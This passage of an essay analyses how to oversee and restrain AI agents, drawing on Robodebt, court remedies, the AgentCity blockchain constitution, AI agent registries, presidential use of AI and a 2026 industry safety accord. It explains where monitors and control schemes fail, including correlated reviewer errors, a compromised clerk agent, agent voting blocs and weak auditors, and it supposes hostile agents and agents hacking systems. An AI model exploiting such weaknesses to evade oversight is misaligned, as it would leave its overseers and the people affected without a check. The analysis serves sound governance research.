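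*An enforceable remedy.* The states had asked the judge to allow access only to employees who needed it for their "lawful" duties. She refused because the parties disagreed about which duties were lawful, so the order wouldn't have told the Treasury whom to admit. Rules for a policy engine must be equally clear. An order must also bind someone who can carry it out. Courts can punish officials who disobey, but punishing an AI agent makes no sense, so the order should go to whoever controls the agent's credentials.

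Even a quick court order may come too late. Engelmayer acted within a day, but Elez had received the source code 11 days earlier and had already resigned. Court orders can therefore supplement automatic limits on an agent's access but can't replace them.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how much can happen before a court reviews automated decisions. From 2015, the Department of Human Services (now Services Australia, which runs the Medicare portal) used the scheme to look for people who had been overpaid benefits.

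The scheme took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights. If the result didn't match what the person had reported each fortnight, and they couldn't explain the difference, the department could claim a debt. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost their job and correctly reported no income while receiving benefits. Averaging would assign them an income of A$1,000 every fortnight, including those in which they earned nothing. This simple calculation involved no language model, and it was an unlawful way to establish a debt.

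In 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy approved a settlement in the group lawsuit *Prygodicz v Commonwealth*. He said the Australian government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

People could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that could overturn a department's decision. In 2017 Terry Carney, a long-serving member, ruled in several cases that averaging alone couldn't prove a debt. The department had to follow each ruling for the person concerned, but it kept using averaging on everyone else.

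The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, examined why such rulings hadn't stopped the scheme. The department had accepted its losses instead of appealing to the tribunal's upper level, whose decisions were public. First-level rulings set no binding precedent and weren't published, so other claimants and their lawyers had little chance of learning about them. The department also had no effective system for alerting senior officials to legally important rulings. The Commission recommended creating one and publishing significant first-level decisions.

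Madeleine Masterton, the first claimant to challenge the scheme in the Federal Court, sued in early 2019. The department then recalculated her debt as zero, which left the court little to decide. A second claimant, Deanna Amato, got further with her case. The government had claimed over A$2,700 from her and put her tax refund towards the debt, but when the department checked her actual pay, it found she owed A$1.48.

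In November 2019 the Australian government conceded in *Amato v Commonwealth* that its demand that Amato repay a debt was invalid, and the court made orders to that effect. Averaged income could not by itself satisfy a decision-maker that Amato owed the debt. The government had stopped relying on averaging alone only days earlier, and in 2020 it announced refunds.

Amato had most of what a court needs. She had lost money, the debt notice was a clear decision, and the law defined what counted as a debt. A case about an agent that only pauses payments could take longer to reach court than the four years Robodebt took.

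### An appeal panel inside the organisation

A company that uses AI agents could set up a panel to hear complaints about them. The wholesaler, for example, might let suppliers appeal when its finance agent refuses to pay. The panel could be faster and cheaper than a court, so it may be the only practical remedy for a supplier owed £300. It could hear complaints about unwise decisions as well as unlawful ones, and it wouldn't need a final agency action before hearing them.

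However, the wholesaler would choose the panel's members, pay them and decide whether to keep them. US federal judges can serve for life, and neither the Treasury nor the President can dismiss them for an unwelcome ruling. Carney had less protection than a judge because tribunal members served fixed terms, and a member who hoped for another depended on the government to renew it. Whatever the reason, the government did not renew Carney's term when it ended in 2017.

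A panel's decisions may also not be binding. The wholesaler can treat them as advice, change the rules the panel applies, or withhold the agent's log from it. A court, by contrast, can demand evidence and punish people who ignore its orders. The Australian tribunal shows that even binding decisions may not be enough if each one covers a single person. If the finance agent refuses to pay any supplier whose name contains an accent, a panel that orders one payment at a time will leave the fault in place.

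The wholesaler could give its panel some of a court's strengths. An outside body could appoint the members for fixed, non-renewable terms to protect them from dismissal, as the SEC staff's approval protected Knight's consultant. The wholesaler could publish the panel's rulings and promise in its supplier contracts to obey them and to correct the agent for everyone affected. If it broke that promise, the suppliers would still need a court to enforce it.

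## Dividing power among agents and institutions: AgentCity and related proposals

The wholesaler can set up an appeal panel for its finance agent because it owns the agent. But if agents from the wholesaler, Harlow Packaging and a logistics company arrange a delivery together, no company can write rules for the others' agents, read their instructions or switch them off. *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) proposes a kind of constitution for such cases. Agents write the working rules, ordinary software carries them out, and people judge breaches and penalise the agents' owners.

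### Why divided offices resist one another

Montesquieu argued in *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748) that people lose their liberty when one person or body both makes and executes the laws, because it can make tyrannical laws and then apply them tyrannically. He added that a judge who also makes the laws has arbitrary power over people's lives, and that one who also executes them can become an oppressor.

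Forty years later, James Madison defended the proposed US Constitution against critics who said it mixed these powers. In Federalist No. 47 he called their accumulation in the same hands "the very definition of tyranny". But he read Montesquieu as allowing each branch some say in what the others do, such as a president's veto over new laws, and as warning against letting whoever held all of one branch's power also hold all of another's.

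In Federalist No. 51, Madison argued that to keep the branches of government separate, each office-holder needed the legal means to resist the other branches, such as a veto, and a personal motive to use them, such as a desire to keep the powers of the office. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," he wrote. He therefore wanted each branch to have as little control as possible over the appointment and pay of the others. He made an exception for judges, whom the other branches appoint, because a permanent post soon ends their dependence on whoever gave it to them.

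Applying the argument to an AI agent means asking who chooses and configures the agent, who can replace it, and what it can do when another part of the system exceeds its authority.

### How AgentCity makes and applies a rule

AgentCity runs on a *blockchain*, a shared record kept by many computers that no single participant can rewrite. Its rules are *smart contracts*, programs stored on the blockchain that run as written. Ruan and Zhang argue that people can read the code that agents have voted for, even though they can't see how an agent reasons.

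Suppose the companies' agents have to move 400 boxes by Friday. At least five agents must sponsor a proposal, which might divide the job into packing, transport and inspection, each with its own budget and deadline. An agent supplied by the system publishes performance records, the others take a first poll, and they discuss the options for up to three rounds. At least 60% must then vote. Each agent has one vote and ranks every option, and the option that beats the most others in one-to-one comparisons wins. Software checks the winning proposal against the constitution, then compares the finished contract with what the agents approved.

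Agents bid for the tasks. An agent must submit a hash of its activity record before anyone evaluates its work, so that any later change to the record is detectable. Software can freeze work that looks unusual and refer it to a panel of at least five people. The panel can keep the agent frozen, lower its reputation or confiscate part of its owner's deposit.

Each branch sees different information:

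| Branch | Who acts | What it sees | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislation | Agents | Performance data, but not the internal state of work in progress | Carry out its own rules |
| Execution | Software | The terms of the contract, but not the debate behind them | Change the rules |
| Adjudication | People | The audit trail and the voting record | Start a job or propose a working rule |

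Agents set the budget, deadline and quality standard for each job. Only people can change the constitution or the voting procedure. They also control the settings the system uses to evaluate agents, including how fast reputations change, how much price counts in a bid, the minimum deposit and the thresholds for freezing work.

The bidding formula shows why these settings matter. By default, quality counts for 0.6 of the score and price for 0.4:

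Score = 0.6 × (reputation × skill match) + 0.4 × (1 − price / budget)

Suppose a task has a budget of £1,000 and two agents have exactly the right skills. One has a reputation of 0.9 and asks for £900, while the other has a reputation of 0.5 and asks for £500. The first scores 0.58 and the second 0.50, so the more reliable agent wins. If the cheaper agents could vote to change the weights to 0.2 for reputation and 0.8 for price, the scores would be 0.26 and 0.50, and the less reliable agent would win.

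Power in the human branch is less divided than the design suggests, because the panel that decides whether an agent has broken the constitution can also amend it. This is close to the combination of powers that Madison warned about. Panel members can't judge agents they are connected with, and a two-thirds majority can penalise a member, but these rules restrain individual members more than the panel as a whole.

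AgentCity also depends on four "clerk" agents that register participants, run debates, supply evidence and turn approved proposals into code. They can't vote, and other checks limit what they can change. Ruan and Zhang still treat them as trustworthy and leave the problem of a compromised clerk for later work. If the clerk that publishes the performance records favoured Harlow's agents, it could influence every vote.

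### Forty planned runs and a small pilot

The April 2026 paper reports no results from the main experiment, which was still in progress. Only a pilot had finished, which used five agents and simple Python substitutes for the smart contracts. Ruan and Zhang say the pilot reproduced the conflict between self-interest and cooperation and showed measurable differences between versions of the system. These results support running the main experiment, but they aren't evidence that the constitution would work among hundreds of agents.

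In the main experiment, 200 agents share a pool of resources and have 250 tasks to complete over 200 rounds. Ruan and Zhang compare four versions, each run ten times: no rules, rules in the agents' prompts, rules enforced by contracts, and the full system with financial incentives and adjudication. A second experiment varies the number of agents from 50 to 1,000. Ruan and Zhang published their predictions in advance, including that agents will complete more than 80% of the project's milestones under the full system and less than 40% without rules.

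Halfway through each run, 15 hostile agents join, 20 agents with high reputations leave, and one completed milestone fails an audit. Five of the hostile agents submit identical rankings in the next vote, which makes them the easiest kind of voting bloc to detect. The target is to detect at least 80% of such blocs. Even if the system detects exactly 80%, the planned test has only a 55% chance of confirming that it detects more than half.

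The whole design depends on human adjudicators, but the experiment replaces them with fixed rules, so it can't show whether people would judge cases carefully.

A companion paper, *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026), extends the division of power to companies and whole supply chains. The design includes over 60 specialised institutions, and disputes go to a "Judicial DAO", a decentralised autonomous organisation that operates through a blockchain. Ruan illustrates the design by following an imaginary international settlement from start to finish. The paper has not been peer reviewed. The design relies on a digital token called $NETX, and both papers come from the NetX Foundation, which has an interest in seeing the approach adopted.

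In a separate experiment, *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), agents that share a resource can propose one law per round as a Python function. Software tests each law on a copy of the simulated world, and the agents get up to two chances to repair an invalid proposal before a majority vote. A law can't create or destroy money, but it can change who belongs to the group, so a majority could presumably pass a valid law expelling a minority. Testing is a good way to find mistakes, but it doesn't protect anyone from a harmful law that works as intended.

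Agent networks outside the laboratory have few of these mechanisms. *Governance by Design* (2026) gives their law-making a score of one out of four, based on a hackathon project that weights votes by how much digital currency each voter holds.

### Two reviewers with the same blind spot

Suppose two agents review the logistics company's actions, and each misses 10% of harmful ones. A second reviewer helps only to the extent that it catches what the first one misses. If *p* is the share that each misses and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, the share that both miss is:

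*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

| Correlation between errors | Harmful acts that both miss | Out of 1,000 harmful acts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1% | 10 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55 |
| 1 (they always err together) | 10% | 100 |

If the two reviewers' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the second misses 55% of the harmful acts that the first has missed, so the pair misses 0.10 × 0.55 = 5.5% of all harmful acts. A much worse second reviewer, which missed half of all harmful acts but whose errors were independent of the first's, would be slightly more useful, because the pair would miss 0.10 × 0.50 = 5%.

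The same problem reduces the value of a large vote. If every pair of *n* voters has errors with correlation *ρ*, averaging their judgements is about as informative as averaging this many independent ones:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

For 200 agents and a correlation of 0.5, the answer is about two.

Ruan and Zhang acknowledge that when agents using the same model check one another's work, the correlation between them approaches 1, and they recommend using models from several providers. However, their experiment uses one main model and a second for part of the work. Its agents differ partly through assigned personalities: 60% are cooperative, 25% self-interested and 15% adversarial. Different personalities may make copies of a model disagree about a budget without removing the weaknesses those copies share.

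Using different models from the same developer probably helps somewhat, but the models may share training data and methods, and therefore some weaknesses. The developer could also alter them all. Using models from different developers prevents any one developer from doing so but, as with dual control of payments, a shared operator could still replace any reviewer that objects.

Catching errors and resisting pressure are different abilities. Two models from rival developers may be good at finding each other's mistakes, but neither has an office to protect or a career to lose, so making different errors is not enough to meet Madison's condition.

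AgentCity tries to get around this by relying on the owners' interests. Harlow's owner could lose a deposit if its agent cheats, while the logistics company's owner wants its own agent to win work. These conflicting interests could provide a check if the owners are independent. But each agent has one vote, so an owner who registers 60 of 100 agents controls a majority. The required deposits make this more expensive but don't prevent it. AgentCity looks for agents with suspiciously similar rankings, but agents that run on the same model may rank proposals alike without coordinating, so the detector might flag honest agents. It might also miss a bloc that votes together only occasionally.

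Kolt (2026) argues in *Superintelligence and Law* that designing agents to follow the law becomes harder when agents also help to write, interpret and enforce it. AgentCity limits this problem by keeping the constitution under human control, but agents would still write the rules for everyday work.

### A registry for agents

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, November 2026) proposes putting the outside check in an independent legal registry. Each AI system would be a registered legal object tied to at least one identified person or organisation. A signed legal document would govern what the agent may do, and software would apply it each time the agent acts. The proposal also includes a way to revoke an agent's authority, which it calls a "legal kill switch".

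Blycha and colleagues argue that existing login standards can establish that an agent exists and has technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether someone validly granted its authority. A valid bank token, for example, doesn't prove that the wholesaler's treasurer was allowed to delegate payments to an agent.

Suppose the finance agent has paid several wrong accounts. If the registry could limit the agent's legal authority to reading invoices, a bank that consulted the registry would refuse the agent's next payment, even if the wholesaler had forgotten to cancel its key. If the registry ended the agent's authority, other companies would also know not to accept its orders. AgentCity's human panel can freeze an agent only within the system it governs, while a registry's restrictions could reach every company that agreed, or was legally required, to check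 the registry.

The registry wouldn't cover unregistered agents, which could still use websites that accept anonymous visitors, as the Medicare portal did. Blycha and colleagues list participants outside the framework among its limits. They also leave open how the registry would be governed, grounded in legislation and tested in practice.

Governing the registry may be the hardest of these. An office that can end any agent's legal standing could shut down a newspaper's research agents or an opposition party's fundraising agents. It would need some protection from the government of the day, and the agents' owners would need a way to challenge its decisions in court. A single registry also gives attackers a single target. A hospital whose scheduling agent lost its standing by mistake would need it restored within minutes.

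### When the owner is a president

AgentCity and the registry both tie an agent to a responsible owner. If that owner is a government, controlling the agent's conduct solves only part of the problem, because an obedient agent can increase the government's power.

Rozenshtein (2025), a law professor who once worked at the Justice Department, argues in *The Unitary Artificial Executive* that AI could remove limits that a human bureaucracy places on a US president. Under the unitary executive theory, the Constitution gives the president all executive power and therefore control over everyone who exercises it. In practice, nobody can supervise nearly 3 million federal employees, who can delay instructions, misunderstand them or never learn what the president wants.

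Rozenshtein imagines a model trained on a president's speeches, orders and social media posts. Agencies could use it to compare every memo and recommendation with the president's likely preferences. They would then have a presidential "opinion" even on matters the president had never thought about, such as wetlands permits or organic food labels. As an early sign, he points to DOGE's use of Meta's Llama 2 model to classify federal employees' replies to an email offering them deferred resignation. Sorting replies is much easier than directing agencies, so this example is better evidence of willingness to use AI than of what AI can do.

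He expects four other developments to expand what a president can do: more frequent emergencies, near-complete enforcement of laws, personalised government propaganda, and secret military systems that act too quickly for oversight. Near-complete enforcement could expand presidential power legally. Congress set some harsh penalties on the assumption that officials would ignore minor breaches. If AI agents found and pursued every visa overstay, the law would become harsher in practice even though Congress hadn't changed it.

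Lawfare's *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, a research agenda also published by the Institute for Law and AI, explains why officials sometimes resist. The law protects them if they refuse to break it, and they could be prosecuted under a later president if they do break it. They also have their own moral and political commitments, and some leak evidence of abuses to the press. AI agents have none of these motives by default, and a government would design them to keep its secrets. They could also finish an unlawful action before a court could stop it. The agenda starts from the same five mechanisms and mentions that one of its contributors had already argued for them, so it isn't independent support for Rozenshtein's prediction.

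One question is whether developers could build AI agents for government that automatically obey court orders or report abuses to Congress. Such agents would give the courts and Congress a way to resist the executive from within. But an agency that controls its agents could presumably remove these features unless someone outside the agency had to approve changes.

Copies of one model may also resist unlawful orders less reliably than a group of people. If a president gives 1,000 officials an unlawful order, most might obey while a few refuse or alert a journalist. A thousand copies of the same model might all refuse, which would be a strong check, but they might also all obey.

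There is also a good case for using AI in administration. Rozenshtein himself supports it because it could provide faster service, better compliance and less bias. Applying the same rule to everyone could be fairer than letting the result depend on which official handles the case. Unelected officials who delay an instruction may be obstructing a lawful policy that people voted for. A human bureaucracy is not a dependable safeguard either. Robodebt continued for years after tribunals ruled against its method, even though many people in the department could have objected.

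Agents' fuller logs could also make government more accountable, provided that people outside the executive can read them.

Whether the friction is worth keeping depends on the task. Few people benefit when an official takes six weeks to renew a passport, but a prosecutor's freedom to drop a trivial case can protect someone from an unreasonable punishment. Agencies could let AI agents handle renewals but require a named official to approve prosecutions and surveillance, and protect that official's right to refuse. Rozenshtein warns that such approval could become a formality, and that a president can veto legislation requiring it.

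### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page accord on controlling advanced models. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers:

- The company monitors its models during training and use, and ensures that they don't hack or access systems in unintended ways.
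- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and oversees the response.

Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new regulatory requirements. Kumari adds in *US AI accord* that the accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method.

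CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed on 3 December to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 and will "aim" to have their board committees meet by then.

The accord should improve on a company assessing its models alone. An internal team may become used to a weakness that an outsider would notice immediately, and a written report makes it harder for directors to say they didn't know. But the accord gives the auditor little power to resist the company, which hires the auditor and could narrow the audit's scope or choose another firm next year. Knight Capital's consultant had more protection against dismissal.

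Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. An auditor could help design a company's controls and then assess them, or agree not to examine the most serious risks and then give a favourable report. Desai's company sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter auditor qualifications, but her examples identify a real gap, because two signatories could both keep their promise with audits of very different quality.

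Members of the board committee may be independent of the managers who build the models, but they still serve the company. The owner of a website that an agent breaks into has no seat on the committee and no right under the accord to see the auditor's report. The accord covers how companies control their models but does not cover how a government uses them.

Other laws may give the promises some force. On 16 November California sued OpenAI. According to Blycha and colleagues, the suit accuses the company of endangering the public by testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards and of making misleading statements about safety. These are allegations, and the case is not about the accord. But if courts accept such claims, a signatory that advertises its outside audit and then ignores the findings could have to defend that promise in court.
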